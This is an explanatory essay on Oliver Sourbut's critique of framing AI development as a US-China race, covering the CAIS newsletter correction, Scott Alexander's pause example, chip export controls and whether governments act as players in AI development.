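# Oliver Sourbut's critique of careless talk about a US-China AI race

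## The newsletter sentence about China and chips

Politicians, journalists and researchers often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China. Such race talk, which presents AI development as a contest that one of the two countries must win, also comes from people whose main worry is that AI could cause a catastrophe. In September 2023, the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut criticized it in *Careless talk on US-China AI competition* (Sourbut, 2023). He argued that writers who treat "the US" and "China" as two single players confuse their readers and feed an us-against-them mentality, and that this makes a safe outcome less likely. His main example was a sentence about computer chips in a newsletter that he otherwise admired.

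### Sourbut, CAIS and the export controls

Sourbut came to the subject from the technical side. On an old profile page, he describes starting a PhD in AI at Oxford in 2022, after working as a senior data scientist and software engineer. His research there dealt with overseeing AI agents and with safety where several agents interact, according to *Oliver Sourbut (Oly)*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He claimed no expertise in trade policy or China. In the post, he calls himself "a relative governance rookie" and describes most of his remarks as "somewhat weakly held (if forcefully stated)". Not long afterwards, he joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute, and he now works at the Future of Life Foundation.

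The post appeared on 20 September 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. It drew little attention on LessWrong, where the list of Sourbut's posts shows that it received 18 points (readers' votes), three comments and three later reviews. EA Forum readers gave it 52 points and argued about it at more length.

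The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter*, whose podcast edition describes CAIS as a San Francisco research and field-building nonprofit. The newsletter is written for people with no technical background and still appears about every two weeks. The intended audience matters because newcomers can't correct a loose summary the way a reader who already knows the chip trade can.

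The chips at issue are the processors that companies use to train AI systems. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, announced rules to restrict their sale to China. The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. Sellers need a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China or to supply a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. If the factory has Chinese owners, the bureau refuses licences by default. It mainly argued that advanced chips help the Chinese armed forces to design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to plan and make decisions faster. It also cited human rights abuses.

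The control on AI chips applied only above a set level of performance, so it didn't cover weaker chips. US officials have rewritten the rules several times since. In July 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported testimony to Congress that a small number of H200s, one of Nvidia's strongest chips, had gone to China. In November, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described a further rule covering sales to third-party data centres in other countries.

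### The email to CAIS

Issue 19 of the newsletter came out on 15 August 2023, ten months into the controls, and its first item was about chips. In the wording that survives in the LessWrong copy, *AISN #19*, CAIS wrote that the US and China had been "competing for access to these chips for years", and then that "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access". The efforts it listed were smuggling, buying chips just under the legal limit, and investing in a domestic chip industry. The next sentence began "Meanwhile, the United States" and described American efforts in the same style.

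Sourbut calls a country's name an "agentic subject noun" when a sentence makes it the subject of a deliberate act. The core of his post is an email he sent to CAIS about this wording. He wrote that us-against-them messages destroy people's "ability to think sensibly" and tend to close off outcomes that would be good for both sides. By the first harm he meant what LessWrong readers call mind-killing, in which people stop weighing evidence and start defending positions once they take sides on a question. He offered no evidence for either harm and said he expected CAIS to find both points clear without it.

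Sourbut thought the newsletter was unusually accurate and nuanced for something with its reach, and therefore worth correcting. He was not accusing CAIS of warmongering. He also liked most of the item on chips, because after the opening paragraph CAIS named particular companies and used "China" and "the US" only where it plausibly meant the governments. He was puzzled that such good detail had ended up under what he called "a rather harmful introduction".

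### Google, Microsoft and Alibaba

Sourbut called the sentence about years of competition "Kind of true". He pointed out that the buyers of AI chips are companies and other organisations, some American and some Chinese. Chips are scarce, so competition for them is mostly zero-sum, but that is true between any two buyers, including two in California.

He then considered customers. If Google runs short of chips for six months, some people who wanted its AI products will go elsewhere, mostly to companies that sell to the same public, such as Microsoft. Few will go to Alibaba, whose customers are mainly in China. When Microsoft gets a chip that Google wanted, it can therefore gain market share as well as the chip. Sourbut concluded that Google and Microsoft care about each other's chips far more than either cares about Alibaba's and, more generally, that companies compete harder for chips within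 a bloc (a country or group of allied countries, and the companies there) than between blocs. CAIS had not denied this, but a reader who learns only that "the US and China" compete will assume that rivalry inside each country is minor, when on Sourbut's account it is the stronger of the two.

Sourbut granted that governments do shift chips from one group of buyers to another. But the government that acts does not get the chips itself. Some of its measures, such as subsidies for new factories, also increase the supply, so one buyer's gain need not be another's loss.

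This seems right about what companies want, although Sourbut gave no figures and said only that observation so far bears it out. It does not settle whom a company would side with. In a comment under Sourbut's post, Ben Millwood, who said he was reporting a casual spectator's instincts, agreed that Google probably gains more from a failure at Microsoft than from one at Alibaba. He added that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still seem likelier to cooperate with one another than with Alibaba or Tencent, because they share courts, a language and a social world. He suggested that American companies are perhaps "simultaneously closer friends and closer enemies". Sourbut thought this was a better model than the usual one. He also tentatively thought that an internet company where he once worked had done more business with firms in China than with its American competitors. One company's dealings are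 weak evidence of a general pattern. The argument also leaves out what the US government wants, which another commenter pressed him on.

### What "China" might mean

The sentence about China's "several efforts" annoyed Sourbut more. "Who is this 'China'?" he asked, and had one entity really done all of these things, with some common end in view? He later thought his tone unkind, but he stood by the question. In the post he looked for a meaning of "China" that would make the sentence true, and invited readers to offer a better one. His candidates, with what each would need:

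- The Chinese government. This is the ordinary meaning when a country "makes efforts", and it needs officials to have carried out or directed the smuggling, the buying and the investing. Sourbut calls it "baldly false".
- A government that will seize the gains later. Officials merely allow or encourage what companies do, and the writer counts it as the government's doing because the state will eventually take over the chips, the staff or the finished systems. That needs an argument about how fast and how completely a government could do so, and about whether it could then use them to hurt others without hurting itself.
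- An economy. Chinese companies' success with AI might tip the balance of power between governments in some risky way. The writer would have to argue for that step. An economy of over a billion people also doesn't make "efforts" with a plan in mind.
- People and organisations in China. Sourbut thinks this fits the facts best. It gives no support, however, to a story about two rival countries. A writer who fears what private organisations might do with AI has reason to fear them everywhere, unless conflict between companies is much worse across blocs than within them.
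- A government that others perceive as acting. Here the worry is that the appearance of competition inflames older conflicts. The writer would need to present it as an appearance, and to show that it has this effect.
- A government that reacts to provocation. This needs Chinese officials to have cited American provocation as their reason in each case. Sourbut finds the meaning clear and the claim, for these activities, false.

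The CAIS sentence describes an "effort to preserve" something, which implies that someone has a purpose. Everyday sentences such as "Germany exports cars" also use a country's name as shorthand, but they don't imply a plan. Plenty of readers will have taken CAIS to mean people and organisations in China without noticing that they had made a choice. But with "Meanwhile, the United States" following closely, a newcomer would naturally picture two players taking turns. Sourbut also objected to the American half, though less strongly, and guessed that English-speaking writers had a closer view of the nuance on that side.

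### Whether the sentence was false

The purchases of chips just under the limit are the clearest case in his favour. CAIS itself explained further down the page that Nvidia had answered the controls by designing a chip with performance slightly below the threshold, and that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion worth. Malay Mail (2023), citing the Financial Times, gives the breakdown: $1 billion for about 100,000 of Nvidia's A800 processors for delivery that year, and $4 billion for processors to follow in 2024. So the buyers were four internet companies, the seller was American, and the sales were legal at the time. Nothing in either account gives the government in Beijing a part in the orders. (The gap closed about a month after Sourbut's post, when, as Fortune (2023) reported, new US rules caught the A800 and its sister chip, the H800.)

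Smuggling is less clear-cut. The best account from before the newsletter is *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*, a Reuters report by Ye, Kirton and Lin (2023), who talked to ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China. All ten could get small numbers of Nvidia's A100, which the US had barred from export to China. Two vendors in Shenzhen wanted $20,000 per chip, double the usual price. The vendors got their chips from surplus that reached the market after Nvidia shipped large orders to big American firms, or through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. The customers were mostly app developers, startups, researchers and gamers. One economics department in Hong Kong had bought four cards. The quantities were tiny compared with the 30,000 or more A100s that a research firm thought a model like OpenAI's GPT would need.

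Buying and selling the chips didn't break Chinese law, yet the vendors wanted to avoid the attention of both the Chinese and American authorities. People who work for a state programme don't usually behave like that. Sourbut added in the comments that both the smuggling and the sales under the limit involved US-based and China-based actors "colluding". A summary that sets "China" against "the United States" puts these partners on opposite sides.

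But one vendor told Ye and colleagues that Chinese local authorities were among the buyers, and stronger evidence of state buying came out four months after the post. Reuters went through Chinese tender documents for *China's military and government buy Nvidia chips despite US ban* (2024), a story carried by The Star, and found that military bodies, state-run AI institutes and universities had bought small batches of banned Nvidia chips over the previous year. The suppliers were largely unknown Chinese firms.

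The pattern has continued. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and it thinks its counts almost certainly understate the flow. These findings show that parts of the Chinese state were customers of the smugglers. They don't show that officials organised the trade, which is what "China has made several efforts" would ordinarily mean. So Sourbut was probably right about who did the smuggling, but "baldly false" was too strong, because parts of the state bought some of the chips.

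His charge is too strong on investment in China's chip industry, because the Chinese government does invest in it, deliberately and on a large scale. Two weeks before the post, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *China to launch new US$40 billion fund to boost chip industry*, reported plans for a third state-backed chip fund with a target of 300 billion yuan, about $41 billion. The earlier funds had raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and 200 billion in 2019. The finance ministry alone planned to put 60 billion yuan into the new one, according to TechNode (2023). If CAIS had written only that China was investing in its chip industry, the sentence would have been true on the ordinary reading of "China".

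A narrower version of Sourbut's charge is still correct. He asked whether one entity carried out all of the activities, and none did. The sentence combines a true claim about a government with a false one about purchases and a doubtful one about smuggling, so as a whole it is false. But a reader of his post could wrongly conclude that no part of the sentence fitted the Chinese government.

### The correction

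CAIS replied publicly on the EA Forum the day after the post. The reply came from Aidan O'Gara (username aogara), whose name appears on many of the newsletter's issues and whose earlier work at CAIS is mentioned in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Aidan O'Gara*. "I fully agree that this was an ambiguous use of 'China,'" he wrote, adding that CAIS should have specified which actors took which actions. He conceded that the wording was ambiguous, whereas Sourbut had alleged that it was false. O'Gara rewrote the sentences at issue and deleted the one about years of competition, since the paragraph made sense without it. The current text of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #19* includes these changes. The table compares who does what in the opening paragraphs of the two versions.

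| Claim | Actor in the August text | Actor after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Years of competition for chips | The US and China | Claim deleted |
| Trade in chips just under the limit | China, as buyer | Nvidia, as designer and seller |
| Smuggling | China | Nobody named |
| Investment in Chinese chipmaking | China | Claim deleted |
| Trouble with building US chip plants | The United States | The US government |
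| Curbs on investment in Chinese firms | The United States | The US government |

This is a real improvement, and it came quickly. O'Gara made small, correct changes to the American half, adding the word "government" wherever the government was the actor. Naming Nvidia is better still, because a newcomer now learns at the start that an American company worked around an American rule. In the August version, that came only after the opening summary, which had attributed the move to China.

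The other changes are less satisfying. O'Gara removed the wrong subject from the smuggling claim by writing that chips "have been smuggled into China", which is accurate but leaves out who smuggled them. He could have named the resellers, whom CAIS described a few paragraphs down in the same newsletter. He also deleted the investment in domestic chipmaking, the one activity on the list that the Chinese government had plainly undertaken. "The Chinese government is investing in its domestic chip industry" would have met Sourbut's objection and kept the information. The item's title remained "US-China Competition on AI Chips", although the sentence with the same meaning was gone.

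O'Gara also wrote that, as a general policy, CAIS tries to avoid a zero-sum outlook on AI development because it can encourage racing, excuse cutting corners on safety and hinder international agreement. But governments often adopt AI policies in order to compete, he said, and a newsletter has to report that. CAIS would therefore keep commenting on how the two countries compete but avoid recommending "race with China". Sourbut called the reply "exemplary and welcome". O'Gara had written that "the US and China are competing", the same construction that had started the argument, but neither of them remarked on it.

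The correction came five weeks after publication, when most subscribers had presumably already read the issue. CAIS also did not correct every copy. In February 2026, the LessWrong copy of *AISN #19* still had the August wording, which described China as smuggling, buying and investing.

Other writers still make the same mistake of putting a careless summary on a careful text. C4ADS names universities, traders and a Singapore importer in its findings, but writes above them that "China has demonstrated a sustained and adaptive ability" to get restricted chips. In November 2026 TechSpot covered the new rule on data centres abroad under the headline *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware abroad* (2026). In the article itself, TechSpot attributes the renting to "a Chinese company".

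## Advice for public speech, and Scott Alexander's pause example

The CAIS sentence was Sourbut's case study, but he wanted to change how people who work on AI safety talk about the two countries in general. His advice is scattered through the post, its footnotes, his replies to commenters and a review of the post that he later wrote for LessWrong. Put together, it comes to seven rules:

- Name the actor, so that readers don't take a sentence about Alibaba for one about the Chinese government. In a reply on the EA Forum, Sourbut added that vague names mislead writers too. They can defend a modest claim about companies when someone challenges them, and afterwards go back to a bold claim about states.
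- Spell out any hidden step, such as a later government seizure of companies' systems. People's intuitions about such a seizure differ a lot and data are scarce, so readers won't all fill in the same step.
- Distrust a summary that falls along an existing us-against-them line, above all when the words come easily. It is more likely than other summaries to be wrong, because the writer has absorbed a lot of material with the same division in it and may have taken a side without noticing. The mistake also does more harm than most, because it strengthens the habit in readers.
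- Keep what other people believe separate from what you believe. Writers on politics often have some third party's reaction in mind, and a reader can easily take "officials in Washington think China is racing" for "China is racing".
- Avoid one-sided coverage, and if you lean at all, lean towards cooperative possibilities. Sourbut thought governments were as likely to want to calm a race as to worsen it. Public talk of cooperation also lets each side know that the other has the option in mind.
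- Read and listen with the same care. The biases that produce a loose summary also make it easy to accept.
- If you argue that the countries are competing, or that they should, acknowledge the progress on cooperation. This rule comes from the later review. Sourbut's main example there is the Bletchley declaration, a statement on AI safety that the US, China and many other countries signed in late 2023. He thinks that anyone who leaves such progress out is ill-informed or is censoring the evidence, perhaps without meaning to.

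Sourbut held most of his views on the subject weakly, and the rules don't all deserve the same confidence. Naming the actor and spelling out hidden steps are good practice whatever one thinks about China, and they take little effort. CAIS made its correction by rewriting a few sentences. The advice to lean towards cooperation is shakier. It rests on a guess about what governments want, which Sourbut called "not very informed", and it is in tension with his request for balance, since a writer who exaggerates the prospects of a treaty is one-sided too. The rule from the review also favours cooperation. Under it, people who argue for competition should mention cooperation, but the reverse isn't required, although Sourbut does mention the continuing conflict over hardware and talent.

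In a footnote he tentatively goes further, suggesting that writers train themselves to be "appalled" when they catch themselves dividing the world this way without a justification. This remedy is odd because he also worries that people stop thinking when politics makes them emotional. Rereading every sentence that has a country as its subject would probably work as well.

### The 1.9999-year pause

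Soon after the post, Sourbut found the same habits in a much better-known writer, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten. In September 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on whether to pause AI development, and Alexander summarized it on his blog in *Pause For Thought*. The summary was out by 9 October, when the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) carried it.

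Alexander sorted the positions into five groups, from no pause to a total stop. He called one of them the surgical pause. Its supporters would pause just before someone builds dangerous AI, because researchers learn more about controlling AI when they have more advanced systems to experiment on. How long the pause can last then depends on how far behind the less careful developers are. Alexander gave China as an example of the "bad actors" who might catch up. He asked readers to suppose that the West is on the verge of creating dangerous AI and that China is two years away. The right pause would then seem to be 1.9999 years, so that the West gets as much extra safety research as possible and still finishes first.

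Sourbut answered in a comment under the EA Forum copy. He called the summary good and useful, and said he didn't necessarily endorse the heat of his response, in which he described the example as "bonkers in at least two ways".

He objected to the example's players for the same reason as in his email to CAIS. The example turns everyone involved into "hivemind creatures in a two-player strategy game with a single lever", when several companies were developing AI at the time, based mainly in the US and the UK and to some extent in China and the EU. He also disliked the choice of China as the standard bad actor. He pointed out that San Francisco had people who openly wanted AI to replace humanity, and that Meta's leaders had spent years dismissing talk of AI risk as pseudoscience.

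Describing the race as having two players hides a coordination problem, because the length of a possible pause depends on which companies stop. Alexander noted that a single leading lab could in theory carry out a surgical pause alone. Suppose, as an illustration, that the leading American company is six months ahead of its nearest American rival and two years ahead of the best Chinese company. If the leader stops alone, it has six months before the rival reaches the same dangerous point. To get 1.9999 years, every company in between has to stop as well, and "the West" cannot simply make them do so. Somebody would have to pass a law or negotiate an agreement among competitors.

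Sourbut also objected to the idea of winning the race. He took "dangerous AI" to mean AI that could kill or disempower everyone, and thought Alexander meant the same. In his view, whoever builds such a system first gets only "the dubious accolade of nominally belonging to the bloc which directly destroys everything". He therefore thought a pause should last at least as long as it takes to make the system safe, however far behind the competitors are. He allowed that there would be tradeoffs to discuss if the danger were milder.

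Alexander's example doesn't specify how long safety work takes, and adding a figure makes the disagreement clearer. The figures below are also only illustrative and come from neither writer. The revised example keeps the two-year lead and assumes the Western developers can act together.

| Time needed to make the system safe | What a two-year lead allows |
|---|---|
| One year | The Western developers finish the safety work with a year to spare |
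| Five years | The lead runs out with three years of safety work still to do |

In the one-year case, the lead is long enough that nobody needs China's agreement. In the five-year case, the Western developers reach the end of their pause and can either build the unsafe system themselves or wait while a Chinese company builds one. If the system is as dangerous as Sourbut and Alexander suppose, everybody loses either way, and only an agreement with the other developers to stop for the remaining three years would help.

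The best defence of 1.9999 years is that nobody knows in advance which case is the real one. A group that can't get an agreement does best to use nearly its whole lead, in the hope that the work takes less than two years. On this reading, Alexander's figure is the longest pause one side can take alone without losing its lead, while Sourbut was asking how long the pause needs to be. The two answers are compatible, but Alexander called his figure "the right length of pause", and a reader could easily think that two years of safety work and a narrow win would be enough.

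Sourbut's answer is also incomplete. He lists advocacy, diplomacy and "aggressive diplomacy" as ways to prevent or delay the dangerous system, but does not explain how any of them would hold every developer back for five years. Alexander considered that difficulty when he discussed a total stop. He wrote that stopping unfriendly countries would take "a diplomatic miracle" or some form of coercion, and that coercion between great powers risks a wider conflict.

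Alexander's example could follow Sourbut's rules without becoming much longer. It might read: "Suppose the leading American companies are about to build AI that nobody can control, and the best Chinese company is two years behind. If all the American companies stop, they gain two years for safety work. If the work takes longer, they will need an agreement with the Chinese company or its government."

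### How much of the framing was Alexander's

Alexander was summarizing other people's positions, and he acknowledged the weaknesses of this one. He wrote that its supporters might not know when dangerous AI was close, or how much of a lead "the good guys" (his quotation marks) had. Sourbut conceded that the example was partly paraphrase, but suspected that Alexander had introduced the West-against-China framing in retelling it. Some of that framing was certainly Alexander's own, since in his closing thoughts he was willing to consider a strong pause if its proponents could secure multilateral cooperation, and otherwise a weaker one "calculated not to put us behind hostile countries".

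Alexander also did better on cooperation than Sourbut's comment suggests, because he raised the kind of cooperative option that Sourbut wanted writers to mention. He argued that the common claim that China would never agree to a pause is no argument against starting talks, because a government can negotiate and then sign only if enough others do. The exception would be if the talks created so much momentum that the government signed a bad treaty.

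The most interesting defence is in a footnote to the words "bad actors (eg China)", where Astral Codex Ten quotes an email from Zach Stein-Perlman of the research group AI Impacts. He wrote that much or most of his concern about China came from wanting the leading labs to be on friendly terms, mostly so that they could coordinate and avoid racing near the end, rather than from China having worse values or less safe labs. He therefore thought it better to have fewer leading labs and, since some would be Western in any case, to have all of them in the West, ideally in the US. He also worried that the US might end a pause early if it realized that China was catching up.

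Stein-Perlman does what Sourbut asks. He says which organisations he is worried about and why their location matters, and his argument doesn't depend on a unified "China" with a plan. It would apply equally if the leading labs were all Chinese and an American one was about to join them. The argument is also specific enough to challenge. It depends on American labs trusting one another more than they trust Chinese ones, but Sourbut had argued that companies in the same market are the fiercest competitors. A commenter on the EA Forum asked why the US should be the ideal home, when the EU and the UK were moving much faster on regulation. But Alexander attached this careful argument to a phrase it doesn't support. The main text describes China as a bad actor, and readers have to open the footnote to find a reason that doesn't depend on China being bad.

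### Alexander's other essays

Alexander does not seem to have replied to Sourbut's comment, and unlike CAIS he left his wording as it was. His other essays show that he understood the objections. He had come close to making both of Sourbut's points some months earlier in 2023, in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* on Astral Codex Ten. He argued there that nobody won the race for electricity, cars or computers in a way that changed the balance of power. He thought a race for AI would have a decisive winner only if AI suddenly began to improve itself at enormous speed, and that its makers would probably lose control of it in that case. He preferred that everyone cooperate on making AI safe, with a win for "the good guys" as second best, meaning companies that care about safety, wherever they are.

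By November 2025 Alexander had moved towards talking about a race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he addressed people who oppose safety rules because they fear a Chinese victory. (*Pause AI*, an index page in an archive of the blog, gives the dates of this essay and the next.) He estimated that the rules then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training an AI system, and that the next round might add another 1%. America had about ten times as much computing power as China, so the rules would cut its advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times. Selling advanced chips to China could cut it to about two times, and he thought this was a far bigger threat to America's lead.

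In a footnote, he says he is "accepting the race framework as a given" for the purposes of the essay, and links to criticism of it. That would have satisfied the rule about separating other people's beliefs from one's own if he had kept to it, but he goes on to say that people who worry about AI safety "actually want to win the race with China" because they don't want dictators to control superintelligence. This is his own view, and it differs from the 2023 essay, in which he had trouble caring which leader ended up in control.

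The essay also repeats the CAIS mistake. Alexander describes a Chinese national plan to catch up in chip production over ten years and smuggle in American chips in the meantime. He says this part of the essay comes mostly from personal conversations, and he offers no evidence that the government directs the smuggling. Elsewhere he is more careful not to treat China as a hivemind. He notes that China has its own debate about whether it can prioritize safety, and suggests that an American commitment to safety would give the "pro-safety Chinese factions" more room.

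In March 2026 he returned to the pause in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue. One speaker proposes that the US and China negotiate a pause that both can monitor and enforce. The other keeps responding as if the proposal were for America to stop alone, even after the supporter explains that each country would monitor the other's data centres, that people could keep using existing chatbots, and that China has the stronger incentive to pause because it is behind.

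By Sourbut's standard, "China" and "America" are the right words here, since governments would sign such a treaty. The dialogue also presents a cooperative option to a large audience, and its joke is about somebody who can't listen. Alexander's supporter does overstate one claim, that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause". This is fair to the activists the supporter quotes, who all ask for an international agreement. But one lab could have carried out the surgical pause of 2023 alone, and Alexander had been willing to consider a weak pause without China's agreement, provided it ended before America's lead ran out.

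## Whether governments are players in AI development

The US and China can be rivals in the ordinary sense only if their governments take some part in the contest. Sourbut wrote in September 2023 that nations were plainly "not currently meaningful players in AI development and deployment", unless they were keeping secrets on the scale of a conspiracy. If there was an AI race at all, he thought it was between companies, mainly in the US and the UK, with little or no oversight from governments or armed forces. The best objections on the EA Forum concerned this claim, which is now the most outdated part of the post.

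### The takeover question

Sourbut saw one way to defend talk of national rivals. A writer might believe that governments could quickly become major players by taking over their domestic AI industries. Sourbut therefore suggested that the disagreement depends on how quickly, completely and coherently Washington or the Chinese Communist Party could take control of the researchers, AI systems and computing power within its borders and turn them to destructive ends, and on when it would want to.

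A writer has some reason to count Alibaba's chips as the government's if Beijing could take over the company within weeks and would do so in any serious crisis. But if a takeover would take years, and half the researchers would leave first, the chips count only as Alibaba's.

The destructive ends also had to be "excludable", meaning that a government could hurt others without hurting itself. Nuclear weapons are fairly excludable, but bioweapons are much less so because a disease can spread back to the country that released it. Sourbut thought hostile uses of AI looked more like bioweapons, since nobody could reliably make AI do what its owner wants, and that this gave governments less reason to try them. He expected the incentive to grow if developers spread systems that could follow an order such as "figure out what I want and make it happen". Some progress in controlling AI would therefore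 make it more tempting to seize, which was partly why he supported research on AI that serves several people or groups at once.

### Stephen Clare on chips and subsidies

In a comment on Sourbut's post, Stephen Clare agreed with him about the framing and added that country names mislead people more about China than about the US. Readers of the forum know that American policy comes out of fights between agencies, parties and factions, but they are less likely to imagine such fights when they read that "China" did something.

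But Clare thought Sourbut was too confident about governments. He argued that American export controls might cripple Chinese AI development. Governments also decide which regulations their companies face and give chip companies large subsidies, up to $150 billion in China by his figure. Historically, the US military and space programme provided much of the early demand for semiconductors, he added, and the chipmaker TSMC began when Taiwan's government invited Morris Chang to start a semiconductor company and supplied half of the initial funding.

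Sourbut replied that he had never meant to deny that governments had any influence. He meant that they had had "little to no say in the course or nature of AI development", and that their recent measures were "coarse economy-level lever-pulls". As a better short version, he suggested that governments were mainly passive except for coarse interventions at the level of the economy. He said governments started and directed the work in the space race and the nuclear arms race, so it was right to describe them as competitors there, but he wanted different language for AI because the situation was different.

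The narrower claim is easier to defend, and Sourbut admitted that he had been unclear about where he drew the line. Still, he retreated from a bold claim to a modest one, and in the same comment he criticized other writers for doing this. "Coarse" influence also isn't necessarily minor. A government that halves the number of chips a company can buy has no say in how the company designs its models, but it may determine whether the company can build the best ones.

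By then, the armed forces were also buying AI. Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, won a $249 million deal from the Defense Department in 2022, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Clare was also "pretty confident" that the US government cares a lot about whether Google or Alibaba has more chips, even if Google worries more about Microsoft's chips than about Alibaba's. Sourbut's reply did not address this point. Governments can compete with each other over the same chips even when companies compete mostly with rivals in their own country. Sourbut's argument about customers applies only to the companies.

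### Why people group companies by country

Ben Millwood tried to explain the habit without defending it. He noted that American companies share courts and a language, which makes them more likely to cooperate with one another. He also thought that feelings about accountability played a part. An American voter has a tiny say in the US government, and might own shares in an American company or hope that the government will put pressure on it, but has no influence over Alibaba. Millwood suspected that people therefore see American companies as open to reason, or at least to coercion, and Chinese companies as having no obligation to listen. He also had the impression that the Chinese government was more willing than the US government to seize or direct private resources, and recalled that it had more or less ordered a hundred-billion-dollar industry to shut down.

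Sourbut found these reasons plausible as an explanation of other people's mistakes. His main counterexample was that smuggling and sales just under the legal limit both needed American and Chinese partners. That is a good answer to the idea that companies deal mainly with their compatriots, but it doesn't address Millwood's point about Beijing. He responded to that point by asking what it would mean for a government to "step in". A government might direct companies towards aggressive national aims, but it could just as readily regulate them and make them spend more on safety, turn out to be powerless, or stay passive until too late. He thought that writers who speak of national rivals have assumed the first of these without saying so.

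Sourbut had asked Clare whether people really think that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic *are* the United States. Another commenter replied that most educated people don't expect the government to nationalize these companies, but do expect them to pay taxes in the US, hire more people there and bring it other economic benefits, as the early American lead on the internet did. According to the commenter, people also expect the companies to raise national morale, reflect American norms, obey American regulators, and provide assets that the US could use in a war and deny to China.

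This list is a substantive answer, and it gives "the US is ahead in AI" a sensible meaning that doesn't involve a takeover. Sourbut does not seem to have replied to it, but he had already told Clare that people who mean such things should say so. The list supports his point, because a lead that matters for tax revenue may not matter in a war, and someone who hears only that "the US is ahead" can't tell which kind of lead the speaker means.

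### A privately built atomic bomb

The most determined critic in the thread expected a race regardless of what anyone wrote about it. This commenter asked readers to imagine that the Manhattan Project never happened, and that General Electric and a few other American companies kept experimenting with nuclear fission. The companies would eventually build a working reactor, and the commenter thought AI developers had in effect reached that stage by the end of 2022. Around the time General Electric was building bombs to show the military, the government would have to nationalize the whole business because it would be too dangerous to leave alone. On this view, governments were passive in 2023 only because AI was still too weak to be worth seizing.

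The commenter expected every great power to nationalize its AI companies, reasoning that nationalization works and that competitors who see they are losing copy whatever works. If so, careful wording changes nothing, and denying the race is a kind of misinformation.

Sourbut thought the story plausible but not inevitable. He suggested that if scientists had raised fears about the bomb, such as nuclear winter, in a less distrustful world, governments might have coordinated to avoid the danger. He thought there was at least a little less distrust now, and that careless talk could undo that. He also argued that writers who are unsure whether a race is certain should word their claims carefully, since this takes only a few extra words and writing as though a race were certain could help to bring one about.

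They also disagreed about whether AI is more like a bomb or a disease. The commenter argued that a dangerous AI could not spread like a germ, because it would find no other hardware able to run it. They estimated that one copy of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, needed at least 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that a dangerous superintelligence would need more than 10,000 in a single fast cluster. They concluded that a government could test many systems in isolation and use only the reliable ones. Most of this argument depends on the larger figure, and the commenter did not explain how they reached it.

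Another weakness of the comparison with General Electric is that AI companies sell to everybody, while only the government can lawfully buy a bomb. A government that wants AI for its army can buy it like any other customer, and it can restrict what a company sells without owning the company.

In the same exchange, Sourbut named the Communist Party as the investor in China's chip industry, which is hard to reconcile with his use of "baldly false" in his post.

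### American orders about chips and models

Export controls, Clare's first example, have become much less coarse. The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, also covers chips that never enter China. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company that is based in China or whose ultimate parent is. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because they might end up elsewhere. Qualifying buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the deal.

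US officials now group companies by where they have their head office, which is the grouping Sourbut objected to. For data centre access, they count a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore as Chinese. Clare's remark about Google and Alibaba is now a fair description of American regulations. But the US government is hardly unified on this policy, since it had let some of Nvidia's H200 chips into China earlier in the year.

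Rules about chips affect how much computing power a company has. On 12 June 2026 the US government went further and intervened over particular models. It ordered the suspension of all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two powerful models from the American company Anthropic. The order covered foreign nationals inside the US, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the company said it would have to switch off both models for all its customers to comply.

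Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on 30 June after a review of national security concerns. The restrictions had followed a Pentagon decision to flag Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the company still didn't know the reason for the restrictions.

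The government targeted two products of one company rather than the economy as a whole, and for eighteen days it restricted who in the world could use them. Neither Sourbut's phrase "little or no oversight" nor "mainly passive" describes that. But the episode doesn't fit a story of two national teams either, because the American government acted against an American company, and customers in allied countries lost access along with everyone else.

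### How close Washington is to a takeover

The June order is also the best evidence so far on Sourbut's crux. It suggests that Washington can very quickly stop a company from offering a model. It doesn't show that Washington could make the company's researchers build something else, which a takeover for destructive ends would require. That would probably be much harder, because it is far easier to order people to stop work than to make them do it well.

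The companies can't easily move abroad, however. In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, argues that the executive branch could use existing export controls to stop a company from moving large numbers of chips abroad, and other laws to block the payments. It concludes that companies can't use the threat of leaving to fend off regulation. If that is right, the "could" half of the crux has a clearer answer than it had in 2023, at least for chips, though researchers can still resign.

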